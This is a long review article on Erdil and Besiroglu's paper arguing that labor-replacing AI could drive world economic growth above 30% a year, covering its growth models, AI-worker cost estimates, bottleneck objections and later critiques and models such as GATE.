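# Erdil and Besiroglu's "Explosive growth from AI automation": the argument, the objections and the debate since

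## What the paper claims and what counts as explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation: A review of the arguments* is a paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on whether artificial intelligence (AI) that can take over human work would raise world economic growth about tenfold, to 30% a year or more. They wrote it for Epoch, now Epoch AI, a research organization that studies how AI is developing, and published it in September 2023; a third version followed in July 2024. They weigh three arguments for such explosive growth against nine objections, and conclude that it is "about as likely as not" to happen this century if such AI arrives this century.

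The claim is conditional on labor-replacing AI, meaning AI able to do most or all of the economically useful tasks that people do. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what would happen to output if such AI existed. They do not try to show that anyone will build it, and refer readers to other people's forecasts for that. A chatbot that speeds up office work does not meet the condition, and neither does a system that takes over one whole profession. A decade of impressive AI and ordinary growth would therefore not refute the claim, so long as people were still doing much of the work.

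### The 30% threshold

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Erdil and Besiroglu define growth as explosive when GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing with the highest earlier value, rather than the previous year's, excludes recoveries. If a war cut world output by a third and peace restored it within a year, output would grow by 50% in that year but only return to its earlier level.

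The 30% figure comes from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. At 30% it would double in about 2.6 years and be nearly fourteen times as large after a decade. No big economy has come close to that rate. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, with single years of around 15%, while catching up with countries that already had the technology.

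Annual growth of 30% looks less outlandish over a longer span of history. In the historical estimates Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be one more tenfold step. But the ancient figures are very uncertain, and output per person in the richest economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year for some 150 years. Davidson thinks both records deserve some weight, but that neither settles the question without a theory of why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating.

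A single year of fast enough growth meets the definition, so the paper's claim does not require the boom to last. Economists distinguish a lasting rise in the growth rate from a level effect, a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its old pace. A large enough level effect would count as explosive growth if it happened within a few years.

### Why labor is the special input

Growth economists model output as depending on a few inputs, chiefly labor and capital (machines, buildings, computers), and on total factor productivity, usually written A. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. If A doubles while the workers and machines stay the same, output doubles. A represents technology and ideas, though in practice it also includes better organization and any other influences on output that are missing from the statistics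 on inputs.

An input is accumulable if investing output in it raises its stock. Capital is the standard example, since a society that produces more can build more machines, which then produce more. Human labor used to be similar, because more food meant more surviving children. But from about 1880, people in developed countries had fewer children as they grew richer, and extra output went into higher living standards. Today no amount of investment will double the adult workforce in five years.

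Without more workers, extra capital runs into diminishing returns. In Davidson's example, handing out more good laptops around the world at first helps people get more done, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one. Returns to scale, by contrast, describe what happens when all the inputs rise together. If an economy copies every factory and staffs the copies with a second workforce just like the first, output should double, which means constant returns. Both sets of factories can use the same solar panel design at once, so nobody has to invent it twice. If the design also improves, output more than doubles, which gives increasing returns to labor, capital and technology taken together.

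If a computer, with a robot attached where necessary, can do a worker's job, firms can increase the supply of labor by investing in computers and robots. The paper's central idea is that this restores the old feedback loop, now with AI workers. More output pays for more of them, they produce more output, and some of them do research that raises A. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary for general readers, describes labor as probably the only key input that cannot currently grow in line with the economy. The "probably" matters because land, energy or something nobody has thought of might be the next shortage. How much growth would speed up depends on the growth equations and on the price of an AI worker.

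### Forerunners, and a misreported probability

The idea predates the 2023 paper. Robin Hanson put machine intelligence into a simple growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, computers first take only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise because the machines complement the remaining workers. Later they take most jobs, and wages can fall. Aghion, Jones and Jones gave what is still the main reason to doubt the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

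Trammell and Korinek (2020) then reviewed the available models in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In the 2023 version, they report as a robust result that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. They also find that wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total output. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth also concerns total output and does not specify how it is distributed.

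Davidson's report is the closest forerunner, but Erdil and Besiroglu misreport its main number. They cite Davidson as giving explosive growth a probability of about 30% conditional on advanced AI. In Davidson's appendix, 30% is the overall probability by 2100, which already accounts for the chance that the AI never arrives. He puts about 45% on AI that can do any remote job as well as a top human worker arriving by 2080, early enough to affect growth by 2100. Given such AI, he puts 80% on a strong tendency toward explosive growth and 75% on no unforeseen bottleneck preventing it, which makes 60%. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total to roughly 30%.

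The paper's conditional estimate should therefore be compared with Davidson's 60%, which he says would have been 75% if he had not broken the question into parts. His test is also harder to meet, since his appendix counts only a period of more than ten years in which output *per person* grows by over 30% annually. Erdil and Besiroglu are, if anything, a little more cautious than Davidson, although the paper's citation of him suggests the opposite. None of these numbers is firm. Davidson writes that on another day his overall figure might have been 15% or 60%.

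### The arguments, the objections and the verdicts

Erdil and Besiroglu use "unlikely" to mean a probability of 10% to 33%, "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 10%, and "about as likely as not" to mean 33% to 66%. They rate each objection by how likely it is to block explosive growth once labor-replacing AI exists. They comment on the three supporting arguments but don't rate them on this scale.

| Argument or objection | In brief | The paper's verdict |
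|---|---|---|
| **For:** increasing returns | With labor accumulable, growth feeds on itself and speeds up | The strongest argument, according to Epoch AI's summary |
| **For:** a fast-growing AI workforce | If AI workers are cheap, investment multiplies them quickly | Some evidence; the authors do not strongly endorse the exact figures |
| **For:** a one-time surge | Automating most tasks within a decade lifts output enormously | Shakier than the other two |
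| **Against:** regulation | Governments restrict the training or use of AI | Unlikely |
| **Against:** other scarce inputs | Land, energy or slow-building capital holds output back | Unlikely |
| **Against:** slow automation | The effect spreads over too many decades | Unlikely |
| **Against:** alignment difficulties | AI is too unreliable to work without human supervision | Unlikely |
| **Against:** harder research | New ideas become too costly to find | Very unlikely |
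| **Against:** measurement | Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| **Against:** taste for human work | People want certain services from other people | Very unlikely |
| **Against:** past technologies | Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| **Against:** physical limits | The laws of physics cap production | Very unlikely |

The table lists five objections that each have a 10% to 33% chance of being decisive, which is not negligible. They overlap, which makes their probabilities harder to add up.

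The headline odds also shift within the paper. In the introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century at about even. In the discussion, they give even odds only for explosive growth conditional on labor-replacing AI. Epoch AI's summary gives the joint odds, as "about even" in one place and "slightly better than even" in another. The two statements agree only if the AI is close to certain to arrive. Even at 66%, the top of the conditional range, a joint probability of one half requires a 76% chance of labor-replacing AI by 2100. The difference matters little to someone who already considers its arrival nearly certain. For everyone else, the conditional version is the one to quote, because it is the one Erdil and Besiroglu argue for.

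Erdil and Besiroglu also made a smaller change between versions. In the second, they admitted that they had grown partial to the idea of explosive growth, and they dropped that passage from the third. No equation depends on this partiality, but the verdicts in the table are their own judgments of the evidence, so it is useful to know which way they were leaning.

### Would official statistics register the growth?

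Because the definition uses GWP, the world economy could change radically and the claim could still be false by that measure. Erdil and Besiroglu consider two ways this could happen. Statisticians might undercount output, or they might count it correctly and still miss much of what people gain, since a free search engine or encyclopedia adds little to measured output however useful it is.

On undercounting, Erdil and Besiroglu concede that statistical agencies are slow to include new kinds of product (electric vehicles took years), that the figures may be published too rarely to catch a short burst of growth, and that mismeasurement partly explains why the gains from information technology looked so small. But they cite studies that compare early estimates of national output with later, more thorough ones. In large, rich economies, the revisions don't consistently raise or lower the estimates,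 and six comprehensive US revisions between 1985 and 2009 fit this pattern.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A revision is the difference between a hurried estimate and a careful one, usually made by the same agency and counting much the same things. If both estimates omit something, the revision won't show it. The studies also cover only the countries with the best statistics, while GWP covers every country.

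The evidence on free goods is more direct. Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik estimated in 2017 that including free digital content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. Growth averaged 2.5% over the period, so the omission was about one-hundredth of measured growth. Other estimates, for services such as Facebook, are a few tenths of a percentage point. Erdil and Besiroglu take one-tenth of measured growth as a rough upper limit on the omission.

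If that ceiling also applied in an AI boom, true growth of 30% would be measured as roughly 27%. That falls just short of the definition of explosive growth but is still far above normal. For true growth of 30% to be measured as 10%, the accounts would have to miss 20 percentage points a year, several hundred times the 2017 estimate. This seems an adequate answer to the worry about free content in the familiar sense.

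It is less reassuring about products that have no precedent. Between 1995 and 2014 most spending still went on recognizable things, so statisticians could compare their prices from one year to the next. A product that did not exist last year has no earlier price to compare, and an economy doubling every few years might be full of such products. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of "serious ambiguities" in accounting for output once AI brings major new product varieties, and notes that physical growth is easier to measure. The error could make measured growth either too high or too low.

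The timing of measured gains could also mislead. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points to the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. Firms adopting a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on reorganization and other intangibles that the accounts largely miss, and the measured gains come later. This would delay the recorded boom but not prevent it, so flat productivity figures in the early years of a technology are poor evidence about its eventual effect.

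Erdil and Besiroglu reply that in a booming economy, statistical agencies would have larger budgets, better tools and strong reasons to keep up. They doubt that anyone today can predict a large error that competent agencies will fail to correct. They also argue that if the direction of the error is unknown, it should only make confident forecasts less confident, whether those forecasts are for or against explosive growth. This is reasonable, and "unlikely" seems about right for the objection as a whole.

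Erdil and Besiroglu also argue, as a fallback, that output statistics matter to them only as a proxy. They find it "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) that bad measurement would block explosive growth in a sense they care about. That may well be true, but it changes the claim from a forecast about GWP to one about things like energy use and chip production, which observers can count without deciding what a new product is worth. Anyone checking the prediction would do well to track those quantities alongside the official GWP figure.

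## If AI can do all work: two models of faster growth

Erdil and Besiroglu use two growth models to work out what would happen once AI could do every job. In the first, extra output funds extra research, and growth keeps speeding up. The second assumes no technical progress, and its growth rate depends mainly on the price of an AI worker.

### Increasing returns

If firms can buy AI workers the way they buy machines, a single term can stand for both. Output in the first model is

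Y = AK^β

where A is total factor productivity and K is capital, including the computers that run the AI workers. The exponent β gives the returns to scale on capital. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. A second equation describes research:

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, and I is spending on research. A larger λ means that extra spending speeds up discovery more. A larger φ means that ideas get harder to find at a faster rate as A grows.

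What matters is the ratio λ/φ. If research spending grows steadily by 1% a year, A ends up growing by λ/φ percent a year. Now suppose that capital and research spending both grow by 1%. Output grows by β percent because of the capital and by another λ/φ percent because of the ideas. If the total is more than 1%, output grows faster than the inputs it pays for, the next round of investment is proportionally larger, and growth accelerates. The condition for hyperbolic growth is therefore

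λ/φ + β > 1

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that US research productivity halves about every 13 years. Their results imply a λ/φ of about 0.32 for the whole economy, so β need only exceed 0.68. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu says he thinks it does. He argues that β should be near 1 because copying existing production gives constant returns, and he cites estimates for the US economy of 1 or slightly below.

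Other models lead to similar results. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms automate more tasks as they collect data and build up capital. Output still becomes infinite in finite time, although data has diminishing returns and capital wears out.

### How fast the feedback works

Growth can meet this condition and still accelerate very slowly. This example applies the paper's equations with β = 1, λ = 1 and φ ≈ 3.1. The growth rate is then proportional to output raised to the power 1/(1 + φ), or about 0.24. Doubling output raises the growth rate by only about 18%, for instance from 3% a year to 3.5%. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, output must double nearly 14 times, to roughly 13,000 times its starting level.

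Growth that starts at 3% a year takes about 120 years to reach 30%, while growth that starts at 10% takes about 27 years, during which output has to rise about 90-fold. To reach 30% within 75 years, growth has to start at just under 5%. So increasing returns alone would not bring explosive growth this century from today's growth rate. Something else has to raise growth first, most obviously cheap AI workers.

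Better AI software could help by making those workers cheaper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies a similar equation to the quality of AI software and finds that progress becomes ten times faster after quality doubles about 8.5 times. Software quality can also double much faster than the size of an economy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubles every 9 to 16 months.

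### Land, energy and physical limits

Setting β near 1 means assuming that investment can increase every important physical input, but land is an obvious exception. If landowners always received a tenth of all income, β would be about 0.9 and the condition would still hold easily. But if land or energy is hard to replace, its share of income will climb as everything else becomes plentiful, and β will fall.

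Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much further land and energy use could grow. About 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up, so built-up land could grow about 67-fold. They put energy use at roughly a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. (Elsewhere in the paper they say 0.01%, which would leave ten times more room.) From these figures they get two to three orders of magnitude of room for growth. They argue that even with no gains in efficiency, growth would be explosive if full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise spread evenly over 20 years is 26% a year, so for growth to be explosive, the transition would have to be slightly faster than that, or uneven.

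The room for growth looks smaller when compared with what the worked example requires. An economy that starts at 10% growth needs a 90-fold increase in output to reach 30% growth, and that would use up all the land unless people built more densely. An economy that starts at 3% needs a 13,000-fold increase, well beyond the limits of both land and energy at today's efficiency. Better technology would allow more output from the same land and energy, but the argument depends more on such improvements when growth starts slower.

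They also take an outside view, based only on how often such obstacles have appeared before. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, population, appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They settle on a lower figure, 10% to 33%, because 0.68 is an undemanding threshold and their second model could produce explosive growth anyway. The 40% estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single past bottleneck, but it is a useful reminder that the next obstacle may be one nobody has listed.

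Physical limits are much further off. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the laws of physics would allow enough computing on Earth to run 10^17 virtual workers, about ten million times the present population. Even if each one used as much energy as a person does today, physics would still allow a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. This seems right, and chip factories, power stations and mines will be a problem long before physical limits are.

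### Hammond's objections

Two months after the paper appeared, Samuel Hammond replied in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He argues that models of this kind rest on a knife edge, because growth eventually fades if β is slightly below 1 and output accelerates towards infinity if β is slightly above 1. This holds when only capital grows. When research also responds to output, any β above 0.68 produces explosive growth, which is a wide range. The condition also already accounts for the falling research productivity that Hammond cites against it, since the 0.32 comes from the same study.

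The return on research may not stay at 0.32. Hammond expects it to drift toward zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. With β = 1, any positive return satisfies the condition, but a lower return makes growth accelerate much more slowly. If λ/φ were 0.1, the climb from 10% growth to 30% would take about 73 years instead of 27. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have little evidence on whether the return will last. They still consider it "very unlikely" that harder research will block explosive growth, partly because their second model needs no research.

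Hammond also doubts that increasing returns add up across an economy. He imagines a pizzeria that keeps reinvesting its revenue in making pizza more efficiently. Eventually its customers get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and much of what the pizzeria has learned doesn't help it make them. In newer growth models, research spreads over more and more products, so a larger economy does not grow faster just because it is larger. The condition doesn't answer this objection. The 0.32 describes the whole US economy, so it already reflects any such spreading there, but nobody knows whether it would hold in an economy a hundred times the size.

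His last objection here concerns China, whose boom Erdil and Besiroglu take as a sign that an economy can build factories and machines quickly. They note that 30% growth is only double what China achieved in its best years. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base. He compares this to accelerating in a car, where people survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600. The condition doesn't cover this objection either, and the world as a whole can't buy machines from richer countries, as China could. Still, China's record is decent evidence about how fast construction can go, since China built at that pace with human workers.

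Hammond does expect AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, for a limited time. What he can't imagine is 30% on a sustained basis. The paper's definition asks for only one such year, so the two sides are closer than the title of his essay suggests. (He also argues that consumer demand would hold growth back, which is a bottleneck argument.)

### A growing AI workforce without new technology

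The second model leaves out research and keeps A constant:

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is all other capital, and α is 0.7, roughly labor's share of income. The economy saves a fraction s of its output and spends it on other capital and on AI workers, which cost c̄ each. Erdil and Besiroglu choose A to match the US economy in 2019, with 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital producing $20 trillion a year. In the long run, growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers. Ignoring wear and tear, it exceeds 30% a year if

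c̄ ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

To estimate c̄, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, is 10^15 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) per second. They estimate that this much computing power would cost $15,000 per worker at 2023 chip prices. Growth then passes 30% if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, a normal saving rate for Western countries.

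In the model's long run, each $15,000 AI worker is combined with about $6,400 of other capital, and together they produce about $32,000 a year. Each dollar invested therefore yields about $1.50 of output a year, so an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output grows by 30% a year.

But $6,400 of equipment per AI worker is only about a sixtieth of the $390,000 or so of machines and buildings that the average US worker has in the calibration. In the equation, an AI worker with that little equipment still produces more than a quarter as much as a human does today. That may be realistic for software and much office work, but it is hard to believe for construction or mining. If every AI worker needed as much equipment as a person has now, each invested dollar would yield only about $0.27 a year, and growth at the same savings rate would be 5% to 6%.

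Growth could be faster in the early years than in the long run, because existing factories and offices would suddenly have far more workers. But chip supply would limit this early growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. An economy trying to buy enough chips to run that many more each year would push up chip prices, which their calculation holds fixed.

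### Does the $15,000 figure hold up?

The cost estimate contains a mistake in its units. Erdil and Besiroglu start from Nvidia's H100, the leading data-center chip of 2023, which performs about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They assume that it costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy and runs at 40% of capacity for three years. That is about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar over the full three years, but they treat a rounded version of this figure as the amount *per year*. With the units corrected, an AI worker costs about $36,000, and the savings rate needed for 30% growth rises from 20% to 37%.

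Their energy allowance has the opposite effect. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $30,000 buys about 11 kilowatts of continuous power for three years, while an H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts. Counting the chip alone brings the cost back down to about $19,000.

| Assumption | Cost per AI worker | Savings needed for 30% growth | Growth if savings are 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's main case | $15,000 | 20% | 30% |
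| Units corrected, chip cost only | $19,000 | 24% | 25% |
| Units corrected, the paper's energy bill | $36,000 | 37% | 16% |
| The paper's price, high brain estimate | $150,000 | 100% | 6% |

The last row uses one of Carlsmith's higher estimates, 10^16 FLOP per second. Explosive growth would then require people to save everything they produced, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that such growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. For comparison, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases its projections on a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which automation is complete after 20 years and growth settles at 18%.

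The figures in the table don't allow for depreciation, which the paper treats as negligible. A footnote adds that if capital lost 30% of its value each year, the required savings rate would double to 40%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached. The 30% assumption is more realistic than negligible depreciation, at least for computers, since a chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value each year. At $36,000 per worker, doubling the required savings rate brings it to about 74%.

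Investment also takes time to turn into working factories and data centers, which Erdil and Besiroglu model as a lag between saving and usable capital. A lag of a little over three years cuts predicted growth from 30% to about 18.5%. They consider the effect small enough to ignore next to their other uncertainties, but it matters for whether growth passes 30%, since savings would have to double to make up for it.

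The calculation also omits robots. The paper mentions industrial robots at around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one at that price, the required savings rate in the main case would rise from 20% to 83%. Many jobs need no robot, and prices should fall as production grows, but robots could easily be the largest cost.

Falling computer prices are the best reply to all of this. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a figure that the price of a given amount of computing halves about every 2.5 years, which makes it 16 times cheaper after a decade. The $36,000 worker would then cost about $2,250, and the required savings rate would be around 5%, or 10% with heavy depreciation. AI software might also come to need less computation than a brain, and developers can train their best system once and copy it as often as they like. So the model makes a much better case for explosive growth if labor-replacing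 AI arrives after another decade of price declines than if it had arrived in 2023.

Erdil and Besiroglu also raise the difficulty that adding AI workers, unlike adding people, increases production without increasing the number of consumers. They answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest would multiply output many times without any new technology. But they concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder if AI did little to speed up research.

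### What AI work costs now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, at list prices. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $420 per agent workday, or $105,000 for a working year, though this estimate is crude because it mixes a median with an average. By comparison, a $36,000 AI worker that lasted three years would cost $12,000 a year.

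The two figures measure different things. List prices include the seller's margin, so the computing itself costs less. But an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The researchers chose what to delegate and did the rest themselves, so the $2,400 pays only for help with their work.

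Spending more does not necessarily remove the need for that person. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared what agents and people achieve with the same budget on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor. The agents matched or beat people only up to a budget of between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. METR tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer ones have since overtaken, and its setup probably wasted money on experiments. But no budget in the test bought a full substitute for people on the harder part of the task, so for that part these agents had no cost per AI worker to put into the equation.

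## If some work stays human: the bottleneck objection

Both growth models assume that AI can do every job. If people still have to do some of the work, that work can hold back the rest of the economy.

Suppose a town has 100 workers, of whom 50 grow food and 50 nurse the sick. The residents want food and nursing in fixed proportions, so more of one is no use without more of the other. If machines take over the farming and the 50 farmers retrain as nurses, the town gets twice as much nursing and enough food to match, so output doubles. Output then stops rising, however good the machines become, and nearly all spending goes on nursing because food costs almost nothing. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which activities that are hard to make more productive take a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth.

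Erdil and Besiroglu accept all this in their third argument, which is based on the doubling. If the town doubled its output in two and a half years, it would grow by more than 30% a year over that period. Automating most of the world's work could have the same kind of level effect on a larger scale.

### The size of the jump

Erdil and Besiroglu treat output as the product of a great many tasks:

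Y = A × (average of I^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here I is the input to each task, such as labor. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. In the town, σ is zero. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the lower ρ is, the worse the bottlenecks.

Before automation, the economy does best by spreading its input evenly. Every task gets I, and output is A × I. Now suppose AI takes over all but a share f of the tasks, and does them so abundantly that their input is effectively infinite. Because ρ is negative, infinity to the power ρ is zero, so those tasks drop out of the average and no longer limit anything. The people who used to do them move to the human tasks, each of which now gets I/f. Output becomes

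Y = A × (f × (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

So output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), or equivalently (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). If 10% of tasks stay human and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold, and growth averages 30% a year if that rise takes about 17.5 years. If 25% stay human and ρ is −2, output rises 8-fold, and the rise has to happen within about 8 years for growth to average at least 30% a year.

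These figures depend on people changing jobs. If they can't, the factor is only f^(1/ρ), and the 8-fold rise shrinks to a doubling. The full rise would happen in eight years only if three-quarters of the workforce moved into the remaining quarter of the tasks by then.

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that assuming infinite AI input makes the result look bigger. With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises only 10-fold if AI does ten times as much work on each automated task as people used to. If it does a hundred times as much, output rises 53-fold, but that takes the equivalent of 90 times today's workforce. Jones and Tonetti (2026) raise a related problem in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*: a firm normally switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines improve faster than people do. A sudden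 jump in output therefore requires AI to be much cheaper than a worker when it first becomes able to do the job.

Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that they have no good estimate of f, and that their argument does not guarantee that it is below 25%. Their values for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, come from studies of how easily US firms substitute capital for labor, but the formula needs the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that the capital-labor elasticity is an upper bound on the task elasticity, because firms facing expensive labor can also automate more tasks. They use 0.3 for the task elasticity, slightly below the one-third that Erdil and Besiroglu treat as pessimistic.

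The formula gives these increases in output, assuming infinite AI input and workers who can move:

| Share of tasks that stay human | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72-fold | 400-fold | 22,000-fold |
| 10% | 27-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 25% | 7-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold |
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |

The value of σ greatly affects how much output rises, but whether growth passes 30% depends more on how many tasks stay human and how fast AI takes over the others. Even if σ were zero, automating 90% of tasks would raise output tenfold, enough for nearly nine years of 30% growth.

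### Human services and unreliable AI

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better, and many may always want a human teacher or therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such services as a share f of what people consume. In their model, measured output grows at the same rate as consumers' satisfaction, so the same formula applies. They guess that f is 5% to 10% and σ is about 0.7, which allows output to rise roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold. With f at 25% and σ at one-third, output could still rise 8-fold.

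They add that world output has probably grown by three to four orders of magnitude since the Industrial Revolution, so people relying on this objection in the past would have predicted growth poorly. That figure is too high. Even uninterrupted growth of 3% a year since 1800 would have multiplied output only about 700-fold, and growth was slower than that for the first century. The historical point still holds with a smaller figure. A more serious weakness is that the model holds tastes fixed as people get richer. If machine-made goods cost almost nothing, people might find many new reasons to pay for human attention, and f would rise. Since the objection depends on a guess about f, calling it "very unlikely" seems a little too confident.

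Unreliable AI has a similar effect. Language models sometimes invent facts and references, and a firm that can't trust a system has to pay someone to check its work. People might also deliberately keep AI out of important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu say it is "quite plausible" that unreliability would block explosive growth if it kept f at 25% and σ were about one-third. Yet in discussing tastes, they say explosive growth is possible with the same values if the change takes less than a decade. Both statements can be true if AI becomes reliable only slowly, which would spread the rise in output over many more years.

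Supervision could also limit output more than the formula suggests. If a person had to spend a tenth of the old working time on *every* task, output could rise at most tenfold, whatever the value of σ. By contrast, leaving a tenth of the tasks entirely to people allows a 100-fold rise when σ is 0.5, because everyone can then work on those tasks.

Small bottlenecks add up, because f is the total share of tasks that stay human. With σ at 0.5, an f of 5% allows a 400-fold rise. If taste, the law, supervision and awkward physical work each keep a separate 5% of tasks human, f is 20% and the rise is only 25-fold.

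### A century of automation

The economist Matt Clancy argued from history in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a written debate with Besiroglu. Machines took over unloading ships, assembly-line work and calculation, and workers moved to the jobs that remained, as the formula requires. Rising wages gave firms a growing incentive to automate those jobs too, and spending on research increased. Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year for more than a century.

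Clancy explains this with a simple version of the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Inventing new technology takes many tasks, all of them necessary. Every task needs 1% more hours each year because ideas get harder to find. Machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year, which leaves about 1% more people for each remaining task. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Growth explodes only if machines take over tasks much faster or take over all of them.

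The paper's formula is compatible with this history. Clancy assumes, for illustration, that machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the formula gives growth of 2% a year if σ is 0.5. For growth of 30%, AI would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, or 17% if σ is 0.3. Growth therefore depends heavily on the pace of automation.

Besiroglu replies that automation used to come in small pieces, each of which took human ingenuity and expensive changes to the rest of the business. AI that could do anything a person can would take over many tasks at once, and developers can improve AI by buying more computing power. The computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade, he says. (That is about a million-fold growth, rather than the 100 million he gives.)

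He also thinks Clancy underrates what AI could do while bottlenecks remain. If AI could do 75% of tasks, a tenfold increase in digital workers might match the effect of doubling all human labor. The paper's equation gives about the same result when σ is one-third and nobody changes jobs. If people do change jobs, he expects output to rise ten- to a hundredfold, which requires a σ of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. He thinks severe bottlenecks would delay the boom but make it more abrupt once AI removed the last of them.

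Erdil and Besiroglu concede that a typical new technology is unlikely to cause explosive growth, and they wouldn't expect it even from cheap fusion power. They argue that AI is different because it would let firms add workers by investing, which electricity and computers never did. This argument is good if AI can do all the work, but weaker if some tasks still need people, who would then remain the scarce input, as they were with electricity. The case for faster growth would then depend on AI spreading faster than earlier technologies.

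### Weak links and GATE

Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure how automation affected the US economy. They call tasks "weak links" when each is essential and the scarcest one limits total output. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would have been lost. The share of income going to computers also fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power grew enormously, so the Baumol effect appears even in the technology AI runs on. The estimates of how much work machines took over are less solid, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

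They then simulate the future, with preliminary results. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. The explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also argues, more generally, that growth won't speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

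In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes these bottlenecks. They also disagree about timing. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by then.

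Epoch AI's GATE model gives much faster growth from partial automation, a result that surprised the people who built it. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that in GATE, growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

GATE's result looks less strange next to the paper's formula. With σ at 0.5, automating 30% of tasks roughly doubles output, equivalent to about four years of 20% growth. To keep growing at that rate, the economy would need further automation or another source of growth. So GATE's figures suggest a boom is possible before full automation, but they don't imply that an economy could stop automating at 30% of tasks and keep growing by 20% a year.

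### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

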